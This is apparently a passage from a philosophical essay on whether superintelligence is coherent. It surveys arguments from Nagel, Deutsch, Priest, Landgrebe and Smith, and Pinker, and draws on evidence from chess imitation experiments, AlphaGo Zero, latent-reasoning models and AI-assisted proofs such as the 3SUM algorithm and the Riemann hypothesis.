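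In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), the philosopher Thomas Nagel made the same point with a story. He imagined people who never develop past a mental age of nine. They have a language, which we could translate into part of ours, but they can't understand Maxwell's equations or Gödel's theorem. One of them suspects that there are truths none of them could ever grasp. Another replies, on Davidson's grounds, that this suspicion makes no sense. The second person is plainly wrong. Nagel then supposed that nobody else had ever existed. The equations would still be true, and these people would still be unable to understand them. He thought we are probably in the same position.

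A follower of Davidson can object that we find the story intelligible only because we know what the nine-year-olds are missing, and we can't tell a similar story about ourselves. This explains why we can't give an example of a truth beyond us, but it doesn't show that there are none. The nine-year-olds can't give an example either, but the one who suspects that such truths exist is right.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) that there are probably thoughts we aren't equipped to think. Any mind must have some structure before it learns anything, and a structure that helps it form some ideas will make others hard or impossible. Colin McGinn, in a 1989 article on consciousness, called a mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts can't extend to that property. A monkey, for example, can grasp some properties that a rat can't. McGinn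 suggested that some ordinary property of the brain explains consciousness and that human minds are closed to it, though a differently built mind might understand it easily.

Daniel Dennett replied that a monkey isn't baffled by electrons, because it can't understand questions about them, whereas people can ask how the brain produces consciousness. This difference is real and probably depends on language. But someone can understand a question without being able to grasp the answer, as when Nagel's nine-year-olds ask why a magnet attracts iron.

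Fodor's argument has a different weakness, which is that a fixed structure doesn't always impose a narrow limit. Programmers can write any computation in a language that has only a dozen instructions. The human mind might similarly have a fixed set of basic operations that people can combine to form any concept.

David Roden's *Posthuman Life* (2014) is more cautious than either side. He argues that nobody can set limits in advance on what our posthuman descendants would be like, and that we would have to make or meet some to find out. One of his reasons is that we may be unable to fully describe our own experience, which would make reflecting on it a poor way to discover what every possible mind must have in common. For example, people can see that two similar shades of red differ when the shades are side by side, but often can't remember either well enough to identify it later.

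Davidson's followers may insist that a posthuman agent must at least be open to interpretation by somebody, but they need to specify who. If they mean present-day humans, they have given no reason why our abilities should set the limit for every other mind. If they mean an ideal interpreter who can understand anything that has a meaning, the requirement rules out almost nothing. Le reports that Negarestani also objects to Roden's account, but his complaint is about people who assume that a machine has goals and autonomy, and Roden doesn't need to assume this. Roden gives good reasons to distrust a proof that radically alien minds are impossible, but his position is limited because he gives little reason to believe that they are possible.

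### Deutsch on universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of the theory of quantum computing, thinks AGI must be possible because the laws of physics allow a computer to simulate any physical process, including those in a brain. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he argues that people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that anyone can explain. An AGI would be a universal explainer too, and so a person. It might think much faster than we do, but it couldn't understand anything that we couldn't in principle understand.

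Deutsch supports this by comparing minds with computers. A simple calculator can do only a few things, but a machine that can run any program can be improved only by adding speed or memory. He thinks explanation has a similar threshold, and that people have already crossed it. If an alien's explanation is too long for us to remember, we can write it down, and if it involves too much calculation, we can use a computer. If we could not understand an explanation even with such help, part of the world would be inexplicable to us, and Deutsch regards believing that as equivalent to believing in the supernatural.

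Deutsch's view would rule out Bostrom's quality superintelligence, if this means a mind that differs from ours in kind, but it allows machines that exceed us to any degree. The comparison with computers doesn't fully support his view, because running a program is not the same as understanding what it does. Suppose a language model carries out a trillion arithmetic operations to produce one token. A person doing one operation per second on paper would get the same token after about 32,000 years and have no idea what it meant. John Searle made this point in 1980 with a story about a man in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding any Chinese. Searle concluded that computers don't understand anything, which doesn't obviously follow, but the story does show that a person could work through every step of an alien's reasoning without grasping it.

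Limits of memory and time are the other difficulty. Logicians can use a method invented by Kurt Gödel to write a fairly short statement of arithmetic that amounts to "This statement has no proof with fewer than $10^{100}$ symbols". A proof that short would make the statement false, so if the system proves only truths, there is no such proof and the statement is true. A longer proof exists, since one could go through every string with fewer than $10^{100}$ symbols and confirm that none of them is a proof. But any proof would need at least $10^{100}$ symbols, and the observable universe has only about $10^{80}$ atoms, so no person or machine could ever write one down.

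The example partly supports Deutsch. No mind could work through the proof inside the system, but a few sentences of reasoning about the system from outside are enough to show anyone that the statement is true. A proof too long to work through may therefore have a short substitute. In a more practical example, The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that dozens of AI agents wrote 13 million lines of code in 11 days to produce the first computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A person reading one line every five seconds for eight hours a day would need more than six years to finish it, but mathematicians had understood a far shorter proof for decades.

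However, some results may have no version short enough for people to understand. Some explanations may require a mind to hold thousands of ideas at once. People could write the ideas down and consider them one by one, but they might never see how they fit together, much as someone who heard one note of a symphony each year would never hear the tune. Deutsch can reasonably reply that implants could add to our memories, but he would then be conceding that people as they are now couldn't understand the explanation. It matters less whether we call the difference one of degree or of kind, since the machine would be just as hard for us to follow either way.

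### Saying that something cannot be said

Someone who claims that a superintelligence has thoughts that cannot be put into words is already saying something about those thoughts. This looks like a contradiction, and the philosopher Graham Priest argued in *Beyond the Limits of Thought* (1995) that attempts to mark the limits of thought often end in contradiction.

The phrase "the smallest whole number not nameable in fewer than twenty English words" leads to a contradiction. English has a finite number of words, so only finitely many phrases have fewer than twenty words, and they can't name every whole number. There must be a smallest number that they leave out. But the phrase names that number in twelve words.

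Priest found the same structure in many paradoxes and called it the inclosure schema. Let $\Omega$ be the set of all numbers that we can name in fewer than twenty words, and let $\delta(\Omega)$ be the smallest number outside the set. Two things then seem to hold:

- **Transcendence:** $\delta(\Omega) \notin \Omega$, because we defined the number as one that is outside the set.
- **Closure:** $\delta(\Omega) \in \Omega$, because our definition named it in twelve words.

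Most logicians respond by restricting what counts as a nameable number, for example by allowing us to discuss a language's names only in a richer language. Priest instead accepts the contradiction. He thinks that some contradictions are true, and he uses a logic in which a contradiction doesn't imply every other statement. Few philosophers agree with him, but if he is right, a critic who derived a contradiction from the definition of superintelligence would still have to show that the contradiction wasn't true.

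The claim about inexpressible thoughts doesn't need such a drastic defence, because only Transcendence clearly applies to it. Closure holds in Priest's example because describing a number precisely enough is the same as naming it. But we can describe a thought without expressing it. We can use the phrase "whatever Napoleon was thinking at noon on the day of Waterloo" to refer to a thought without knowing what it was. Similarly, we could refer to the thought that led a machine to a new drug, and know when it occurred and how much computation it took, without being able to think it ourselves.

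Cantor's proof offers a mathematical parallel. There are more numbers between 0 and 1 than finite phrases in any one language, so most of these numbers have no name in that language. We can show this without naming any of the numbers that lack names.

Some ways of putting the claim do defeat themselves. For example, "Nothing whatever can be said about its thoughts" is itself a statement about them. A believer in superintelligence should claim only that we couldn't state what some of its thoughts are. The critic can fairly ask why we should call them thoughts if we know so little about them, but that question is again about our evidence and doesn't show a contradiction.

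Perrier (2026), in *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, finds Priest's structure in a machine that can rewrite every part of itself. A club can replace all its members and remain the same club if something, such as a register, connects the old members with the new. If the club also keeps rewriting the rules for what counts as the same club, it becomes unclear what has survived. Perrier expresses this algebraically with an operator $\hat U$ that updates the system and an operator $\hat D$ that marks the differences among its parts. If $\hat U\hat D = \hat D\hat U$, the order of the operators doesn't matter, and the distinctions by which we identify the system survive the update. If $\hat U\hat D \neq \hat D\hat U$, the update may also alter the system's representation of itself.

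Perrier concludes that the strong self-modification often taken to define superintelligence may undermine the lasting identity that discussions of superintelligence assume. This could matter a great deal to anyone who wants such a machine to keep its values. But it isn't a reason to think that superintelligence is impossible, because a machine that lost its identity by rewriting itself might have created a different superintelligence. Good's and Bostrom's definitions also don't require a superintelligence to remain the same machine as it improves.

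### Proofs that people had to make understandable

AI systems now find mathematical results that eluded human experts, so people can test whether they can understand such results. One example is the 3SUM problem, which asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes about $n^2$ steps for a list of $n$ numbers. For decades, nobody found a method with a smaller exponent, and many computer scientists came to assume none existed. They made a similar assumption about finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network, which takes about $n^3$ steps by the standard method.

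*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both assumptions with algorithms that have exponents of 1.9992 and 2.9995. The practical gain is tiny. For a million numbers, $n^{0.0008}$ is about 1.01, so the new 3SUM algorithm would save about 1% of the running time even if it had no overhead. But computer scientists had used the two assumptions to argue that many other problems were hard, and some of those problems now have faster algorithms too.

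Claude, Anthropic's AI model, discovered the central algorithm. An Anthropic employee had asked an internal version to verify and improve some methods in cryptography, and it developed the algorithm instead. It worked without human input and wrote 16 million tokens, which would take a person about a hundred working days to read. Alman and Vassilevska Williams then worked to understand the algorithm, simplified and strengthened it, and extended it to further problems. They also replaced one of Claude's steps with known results.

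The algorithm relies on a familiar idea. It multiplies two matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers, when only some entries of the answer are wanted. In 1982 Don Coppersmith published a fast method for computing all the entries, based on an algebraic identity of Arnold Schönhage's. The new algorithm skips the operations that contribute only to unwanted entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other identities, without success. Claude had therefore found a working version of their own idea, using concepts they already knew.

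Later in October, Karingula and Lovett (2026), in *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP*, made the argument simpler still, at the cost of weaker exponents. Their proof builds on an identity that we can write as follows, where $u_3 = 0$ and $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ add up to zero:

$$u_1v_1+u_2v_2=\sum_{j=1}^{3}\big[(a+u_j)(c_j+v_j)+(b-u_j)\,c_j\big]-(a+b)(c_1+c_2+c_3)$$

The identity can be checked with school algebra by multiplying out the brackets. The right side uses seven multiplications to compute something that needs only two. But the identity holds for all values of $a$, $b$ and $c_j$, so Karingula and Lovett could choose values that let many entries of the answer share the six products inside the sum. Only the seventh product, which is subtracted at the end, must be computed separately for each entry. Many AI agents helped them develop the proof, which explains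 what AI had found.

In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song (2026) presented another result of this kind in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Their algorithm finds one in time proportional to the size of the network, without random choices. Whether such an algorithm existed had been an open problem for decades. They credited an AI model with the main ideas and described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying them.

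These cases give the explainability argument some support. In the 3SUM case, a machine working alone reached a result that human experts had missed, and within weeks people could explain it in terms they already had. But these cases also show a machine exceeding people in degree, which the critic's argument could not rule out.

A harder test would be a proof that a program had fully checked but no human could follow. It would not be noise, since every step would be valid. Defenders of the explainability argument could reply that their argument is only about results that nobody could *ever* explain, and that people might come to understand this proof later.

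That reply shows why such cases can't settle the matter. Even if people have explained many AI proofs, they may be unable to explain the next one, and a proof that has gone unexplained for a long time may still be explained later. The successes are also a biased sample, because researchers are more likely to write papers about results they have understood.

Mathematical proofs also can't show whether there are thoughts that no language can express. A proof that a program can check is already written in a public formal language, even if no human can follow it. When people explain such a proof, they explain the result, not the process that led to it. Alman and Vassilevska Williams can teach students why the algorithm works, but the students don't learn from this what happened inside the network while Claude was looking for it.

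## Whether systems built from human text are limited by it

The origin claim is that a system made from human language cannot exceed what that language contains. Experiments can test this claim because it is about what engineers can build. If it is true, companies that hope to reach superintelligence by training models on text are wasting a lot of money, though another method might still succeed.

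### When an imitator does no better than its sources

Pre-training penalises a language model by $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose that 70% of the people who write about some question give the right answer, and the other 30% all make the same mistake. If a model gives the right answer a probability of $p$ and the mistake the remaining $1-p$, its average penalty is

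$$-0.7\ln p-0.3\ln(1-p)$$

which is lowest when $p=0.7$. A perfectly trained model would therefore make the mistake 30% of the time, just as people do, and more text of the same kind would not improve it.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove a general version of this. Suppose that $k$ experts contribute equally to the training data on every question, that the answers of expert $i$ earn an average score of $R_i$, and that the model gives each answer as often as the experts do. The model's average score is then

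$$\frac{R_1+R_2+\dots+R_k}{k}\le\max_i R_i$$

because an average can't exceed the largest number in it.

This is the best argument for the origin claim, but it holds only under strict conditions. Developers can make a model favour common answers over rare ones, people tend to write about subjects they know, and training can go beyond imitation.

Predicting a text can also be harder than writing it, as the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out in 2023. Suppose a table lists very large numbers, each followed by the two primes that multiply to give it. Whoever wrote the table only had to multiply, but a model that predicted it perfectly would have to find the factors of each number, which is far harder. Perfect prediction of human text would therefore take more than human ability, though this doesn't show how good real models will get.

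### Landgrebe and Smith on human dialogue

For Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, human language is not a level that machines can't rise above but one they can't reach. Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, argue as follows:

1. No mathematical model can capture how people behave in dialogue.
2. Computer programs implement mathematical models, so no program can emulate human dialogue.
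3. An AGI would have to be able to emulate it.
4. So there can be no AGI.

The third step resembles the constitutive claim, but the argument for it is partly practical: an AGI would have to follow spoken instructions, read insurance claims and deal with customers.

For the first step, Landgrebe and Smith imagine a conversation between Mary and Jack. In the seventh round, Mary says something that Jack can understand only by recalling the third round. It reminds him of an experience Mary knows nothing about, and this shapes his reply, which makes sense to him but seems unconnected to her. Many standard models of processes assume that each step depends only on the one before, which isn't true of this conversation. Landgrebe and Smith add that conversations vary as much as human culture does, so nobody could collect enough examples, and that recordings leave out how each speaker interpreted the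 other.

A language model doesn't make the assumption violated by Mary and Jack's conversation, because the model computes each token from the whole conversation so far. It can't access Jack's memories, but neither can Mary, and she can still answer him. To hold a conversation, a machine has to reply sensibly to what Jack says, which doesn't require predicting what he will say.

Landgrebe and Smith have since restated the argument in terms of ergodicity. In an ergodic process, following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Their example of a non-ergodic process is a gamble in which each round multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average over all players grows by 5% a round, because $(1.5+0.6)/2=1.05$. But a typical player wins about half the rounds, so their money shrinks by about 5% a round, because $\sqrt{1.5\times0.6}\approx0.95$.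 After 100 rounds, the expected holding is about 130 times the original stake, while a typical player has about half a per cent of their stake left.

Machine learning relies on past cases being representative of future ones. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human behaviour is non-ergodic and never provides a representative sample, so a low error in training doesn't guarantee a low error on future cases. That may be right, but the lack of a guarantee doesn't prove a system will fail. People also learn from a limited past and have to cope with a changing world.

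The computer scientist William Rapaport, Smith's colleague at the University at Buffalo, objects that Landgrebe and Smith demand perfection. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), he argues that they have shown at most that nobody can build a complete model of a brain with present mathematics. Alan Turing proved by contradiction that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Landgrebe and Smith cite this as an example of mathematical impossibility, but they offer no such proof about dialogue.

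Rapaport adds that every model leaves things out, and that this is often what makes it useful. A balloonist needs to know about the gas in the balloon, but not about each of its atoms. A self-driving car should have fewer serious accidents than human drivers, but it doesn't have to avoid them entirely. People miss puns and respond badly in emergencies, so a machine could do the same and still fall within the range of human intelligence. Rapaport compares the impossibility argument to saying that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough. He still thought that ChatGPT didn't understand what it wrote, and that AGI would need other methods in addition to language models.

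Landgrebe and Smith's own comparison supports him. *Why machines do not understand* (2023), their reply to another philosopher, compares a machine's partial emulation of the mind to a weather forecast. The weather meets their definition of a complex system, yet forecasts for the next few days are detailed and reliable, as USI's *The mathematical limitations of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023) notes in its account of a seminar on their book. Forecasts are also far better than anyone's guess from looking at the sky.

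The conversations machines now hold are a more direct test. In 2019, Landgrebe and Smith reported that OpenAI's GPT-2 answered only 4.1% of the questions on one test correctly. They thought reinforcement learning could not help, because nobody could score a conversation automatically. Developers soon did so by asking people which of two replies was better, training a second network to predict these preferences, and using its predictions as the score.

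In a 2025 experiment, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people exchange typed messages for five minutes with a person and a machine, and then say which was the person. Participants picked GPT-4.5, which had been told to play a character, as the person 73% of the time. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions.

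Landgrebe and Smith's stricter standard requires a machine to speak aloud, see the other person, do more than answer questions, and keep up a dialogue of any length without the person having to make allowances for it. Some products can already speak and see through a phone's camera. Whether any meets the last condition is doubtful, since people still adjust how they talk to machines, and no finite test could cover dialogues of every length. Present systems disprove the expectation that machine conversation would stay bland and incoherent, but not the claim that machines will never match people in every conversation. That claim matters less to what machines can do as the conversations it depends on become rarer.

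### Averaging out individual errors

Suppose that five advisers answer yes-or-no questions, and each is right 70% of the time. If they make their mistakes independently, the probability that at least three of them are right is

$$10(0.7)^3(0.3)^2+5(0.7)^4(0.3)+(0.7)^5\approx0.84$$

Someone who follows the majority is therefore right 84% of the time, more often than any of the advisers. With 25 such advisers the figure is about 98%. But if all of them learned from the same faulty book and make the same mistakes, the vote is no better than one adviser. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority of five is right just 32% of the time.

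A setting called temperature can have the effect of a vote of this kind in a language model. At a temperature of 1, a program picks tokens in proportion to the model's probabilities. At a temperature of $\tau$, it first raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose that in some chess position 40% of players find the best move and the rest divide equally among six blunders. At a temperature of 1, a model that imitates them perfectly also finds the best move 40% of the time. At 0.5, this rises to 73%, because $0.4^2$ is sixteen times as large as $0.1^2$, and at 0.25 it rises to about 98%.

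Zhang and colleagues tested this on chess games from the website Lichess. They trained models to predict the next character in written records of games, without giving them the rules or a board. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program, at three levels of difficulty.

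At a temperature close to zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. A player rated 500 points above an opponent can expect to score about 95%, so the 1000 model was far stronger than anyone whose games it had seen. Most of the gain came from a few positions where the model avoided a serious blunder. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because better players vary less in their moves, which leaves less for a vote to correct.

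They caution that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not. This is fair because the best move in each position had to be one that many players already made. The experiment refutes the claim that an imitator can never outperform its sources, but only in a modest way.

In a follow-up study, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) invented a world of fictional people and places and simulated experts who wrote about it. A model trained on the writing of 100 experts, who each had only 20% of the facts right, answered over 80% of questions correctly. About 20 experts agreed on each true answer, while the errors of the other 80 were scattered.

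Abreu and colleagues also describe how a model may combine what different people know. One expert knows only the town where somebody was born, and another knows only which country that town is in. A model that has learned both facts may be able to name the person's country of birth, which neither expert could.

### Training on results that a machine can check

Self-play, unlike voting, doesn't need somebody to have given the right answer already. In 2017, David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go from its rules alone. Its network, which at first played more or less at random, produced a probability for each move and an estimate of who was winning. A search procedure used these to look ahead and choose better moves than the network would have alone. After each game, training adjusted the network so that its move probabilities were closer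 to the search's choices and its estimates were closer to the actual result. The improved network then made the next search stronger.

After three days and 4.9 million games of Go against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. It had studied no human games, so nobody can explain its play as a mixture of what people do.

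Developers can train language models in a similar way on problems whose answers a program can check. Suppose a model makes 64 attempts at a proof and two of them pass. Training raises the probability of the steps in those two attempts, so that perhaps five succeed in the next round. The proof does not have to exist in any text. But if all 64 attempts fail, the model has nothing to learn from, so developers usually have to include easier problems.

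Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) questioned how much this kind of training adds. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning and found that the original models solved at least as many problems when given enough attempts at each. This suggests that the training mostly made the models more reliable on problems they could already solve.

Even if that is all it does, reliability matters a great deal in long tasks. If a model gets each step of a 100-step proof right with probability 0.9, it completes the proof about once in 38,000 attempts. At 0.99 per step, it succeeds more than a third of the time. The first model arguably had the ability already, but it would succeed so rarely that people would be unlikely to see it.

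Reinforcement learning still works best where a machine can score the results, as Landgrebe and Smith noted in 2019. Mathematics and programming allow this, but no program can determine whether an apology was tactful or a research question was worth asking.

### Learning from images, actions and measurements

The origin claim also does not apply to data that never passed through human language. In 2018 Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google trained a network on photographs of the retina from about 280,000 patients. Given photographs of one man's retina and one woman's, it correctly identified which was which about 97% of the time. Eye doctors had not known that such photographs revealed a person's sex, so the network could not have learned to do this from a textbook.

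Measurements can help even with the complex systems that Landgrebe and Smith consider beyond mathematics. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, learned from 39 years of weather data. It beat the leading conventional forecasting system on about 90% of 1,380 measures, for forecasts up to ten days ahead. It remains a partial model of a changing system, but it did well on years outside its training data.

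Practical skill is a harder case because people can't put much of it into words. In *LLMs and practical knowledge*, Smith (2024) gives examples such as riding a mountain bike through a forest and keeping children safe in an unfamiliar house. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that the data needed to teach a machine such skills could never exist.

This seems too strong, because sensors can record what a skilled person does even if the person can't describe it, and a machine can also practise. Elia Kaufmann and colleagues reported in 2023 that an autonomous racing drone won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. It had learned mainly by trial and error in a simulator, with corrections based on data from real flights. Flying around a known course is much simpler than looking after children, but it is also a skill that nobody can learn from a book.

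A critic who says that text alone can't produce AGI may be right, but that would make little difference to whether current language models can lead to it, because most of them also learn from pictures and sound.

### Reasoning in numbers instead of words

Some models now reason without words too. When a model writes a chain of thought, it turns each internal state into a token and takes that token as its next input. The token leaves out most of what the state contains. In GPT-2, the state consists of 768 numbers, while a choice among about 50,000 tokens carries less than 16 bits of information.

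Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, removed this bottleneck in a system called Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". Let $h_t$ be the model's final internal state at step $t$, $w_t$ the token it would choose, and $e(w_t)$ the list of numbers that represents this token. A model that reasons in words takes $e(w_t)$ as its next input. Coconut uses the state itself:

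$$x_{t+1}=h_t$$

After a fixed number of such steps, the model returns to words and gives its answer. To train it, Hao and colleagues began with problems that had written solutions. They replaced the first written step with latent ones, then the first two, and so on until no written steps remained.

On logic puzzles with many false trails, Coconut answered 97% correctly, compared with 77.5% for the same model reasoning in words. On school arithmetic it did worse, scoring 34% to the word-based version's 43%. Hao and colleagues proposed that a latent state can keep several possible next steps open at once, while a written sentence commits the model to one. If so, Coconut could think in a way that ordinary prose doesn't allow.

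Later tests cast doubt on this. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, examined Coconut and CODI, a 2025 system that learns to match the internal states of a model that reasons in words (*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, 2026). They interrupted the latent reasoning and made the models answer at once. On the logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answer even with no latent steps. They also used the same data to train models that could answer immediately, reason in words or reason latently. On these puzzles, Coconut's latent reasoning was no more accurate than answering immediately. Its original advantage therefore seems to have come from how Hao and colleagues trained it.

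The latent steps did matter for arithmetic, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe tried to read them. They found the ten tokens that best matched each latent state and searched these for the expected working. In one problem, Carmen takes 10 minutes over a crossword and 5 over a sudoku, and solves three crosswords and eight sudokus. The best matches for three of the latent states were 30, 40 and 70, the minutes she spent on crosswords, on sudokus and in total. They recovered the full expected working for 65% to 93% of correct answers, depending on the model.

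*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar result. In models with up to 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), a simple mathematical transformation turned latent states back into written steps. But finding "30" in a state doesn't prove that the model used it, as *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) cautions in its title.

These models do reason without language between the question and the answer, if "language" means English. But they mostly seem to do ordinary arithmetic in another code, as one would expect when their training started from written solutions, so they don't seem to reason without language in the broader sense of any public system of concepts. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026) turns latent states into a code almost literally, by converting them into new tokens and adding these to the model's vocabulary alongside ordinary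 words.

A better test would be a model that never learned from written working. Jonas Geiping and colleagues (2025) trained a model that runs the same block of layers repeatedly before each token and needs no special examples of step-by-step reasoning. It solved more problems when they allowed more repetitions. On some tokens, such as numbers in arithmetic questions, its internal states moved in loops that don't obviously correspond to sentences. This is the best candidate here for reasoning that isn't a translation of ours, although it may still be possible to translate it, even if nobody has yet.

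### Results that no human text contained

In 1859 the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann proposed a very precise rule about prime numbers. There are 25 primes up to 100, and they get rarer further on. A standard formula, $\mathrm{Li}(x)$, estimates $\pi(x)$, the number of primes up to $x$. If Riemann was right, the error is never more than

$$|\pi(x)-\mathrm{Li}(x)|<\frac{\sqrt{x}\,\ln x}{8\pi}$$

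for any $x$ of at least 2,657 (the $\pi$ on the right is the usual 3.14). For the roughly 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, the estimate can't be off by more than about 1.1 million.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof also covers a generalisation of the hypothesis. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the work, starting with an easier setting and then moving to one in which he hoped to combine two ideas. He says that Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end.

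Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for proofs. Lean checks that each step follows from definitions, assumptions and earlier results (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). People still have to check that the theorem in the code is the one they care about. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians ran several proof-checkers the next day and confirmed every step.

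No human-readable version of the proof exists. Romero (2026) says in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt to write one ran to more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge called an "unreadable travesty of slop". For now, people know that the Riemann hypothesis is true but not really why.

Google DeepMind followed on 2 December with a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture. Every whole number above 1 breaks into primes in only one way, but this fails in some larger number systems. If we allow numbers that include $\sqrt{-5}$, for example, 6 is both $2\times3$ and $(1+\sqrt{-5})(1-\sqrt{-5})$. An object called the class group measures how badly unique factorisation fails, and the conjecture predicts how often each kind of class group occurs. Radar Digital (2026) reports in *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra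 conjecture* that a team of AI agents did the work under the guidance of the mathematician Carlo Pagano, and that a computer checked the main theorems.

These results avoid a common objection to test scores. Landgrebe and Smith point out that answers to published tests often leak into training data, and that OpenAI found flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems it audited from a well-known programming test. They predict that machines will fail on sequences of tokens that were absent from their training data. But no proof of the Riemann hypothesis could have been in the training data, because nobody had one. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that mathematics follows strict rules and so isn't a complex system in their sense, but that would defend only their argument about dialogue, not their prediction.

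Mathematicians guided both projects, so they deserve part of the credit. Claude found the proof about the 3SUM problem without human input, which shows that human guidance isn't always necessary.

The origin claim is false if human language "contains" only the results that somebody has already written down. A defender could also say that language contains whatever follows from what is written, including the Riemann proof, which follows from axioms in ordinary textbooks. In that sense the rules of chess contain every perfect game, and a machine could stay within such a limit and still be vastly better at mathematics than all of humanity.

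Outside mathematics the record is weaker. The research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that no model met, on any task, the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% against that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

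Following Michael Polanyi, Smith argues that science depends on judgement that scientists can't write down as rules, such as noticing that two streams of data are slightly inconsistent, or knowing whose results to trust. Scientists record little of this judgement in their papers, so a model trained on those papers may learn what researchers found without learning how to do research.

Epoch AI's findings are some evidence for that view, but they don't establish a limit. Most human research also reuses ideas, and even the 3SUM proof adapted a method from 1982. Relying on first attempts looks more like a bad habit than a lack of information in the training data, and further training might correct it. It is at least as likely that the models lag in research because good research is hard to score.

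The evidence supports only the first sense of "transcend", to exceed in degree. Machines have gone beyond what people had written, and beyond what people could do in chess, Go and parts of mathematics. Latent reasoning does without English for a few steps, but researchers can often translate those steps into ordinary arithmetic. None of these systems provides an example of a thought that no language could express, and even the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is written in a language that people designed.

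## Whether "general intelligence" names one thing

A machine can exceed people in degree only if it has more of something than they do. Some critics argue that there is no single thing to have more of, because "general intelligence" is only a label for many separate abilities. Critics who call superintelligence incoherent for this reason usually don't mean that the concept contradicts itself.

### Pinker and Aaronson on Superman

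In 2022 Steven Pinker and Scott Aaronson debated what larger AI models would be able to do. In *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*, Pinker asked why anyone would want to copy human intelligence instead of building the best possible driver, translator or dishwasher-emptier. He wrote that only someone who thinks intelligence is an "all-powerful elixir" would care whether the best driver was also a good babysitter.

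The writer Sarah Constantin objected that Pinker himself defends the g factor, a single number that summarises a person's scores on different mental tests. If some people have more g than others, a machine might have more than anyone.

In Aaronson's *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Pinker answers that g describes how people differ and reveals almost nothing about how thinking works. He compares it to a consumer magazine's overall rating of a car. Cars with powerful engines often have good suspension and sound systems too, so a single rating is a reasonable summary, but nobody could use it to learn how an engine works or design a "supervehicle" by imagining a higher rating.

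Some arithmetic helps to explain this. Suppose that people take five tests, and that scores on any two of them have a correlation of 0.5, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The best single summary then accounts for

$$\frac{1+4\times0.5}{5}=0.6$$

or 60% of the variation in scores. It accounts for none of what people have in common. Almost everyone can recognise a friend's face and follow a conversation, so easy tests of these abilities would hardly affect g, although a machine that could do neither would lack a large part of human intelligence.

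Pinker adds that if superintelligence meant very high IQ scores, we would have had it since the 1970s, when a few lines of code could already recall strings of digits far better than any person. He is right that g can't simply be extrapolated. That removes one reason to expect a machine's abilities to rise together, but it doesn't make the concept of superintelligence incoherent, because Bostrom's definition doesn't mention g.

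He makes a similar point about Superman. We would recognise a man with all of Superman's abilities, but no advanced physiology called "superpower" produces them, and nobody could get them by taking more and more steroids.

Pinker explains "incoherent" in two ways. He first says that superintelligence isn't coherent "in the sense of being physically realizable", which is a claim about the laws of nature. After Aaronson objects, Pinker says that it "corresponds to no single actual phenomenon in the world", which is a claim that the abilities have no underlying unity. He mentions square circles alongside miracles and perpetual motion machines, but he never derives a contradiction.

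Aaronson considers a concept coherent if we could recognise an instance of it. By this test, perpetual motion machines are coherent and square circles are not. Pinker replies that he would know a square circle if he saw one, since it would have four equal perpendicular sides and every point on it would be the same distance from the centre. This is a good reply, because a description can be clear even if nothing could satisfy it. Aaronson concedes that one could call "square circle" a coherent concept that nothing can logically match.

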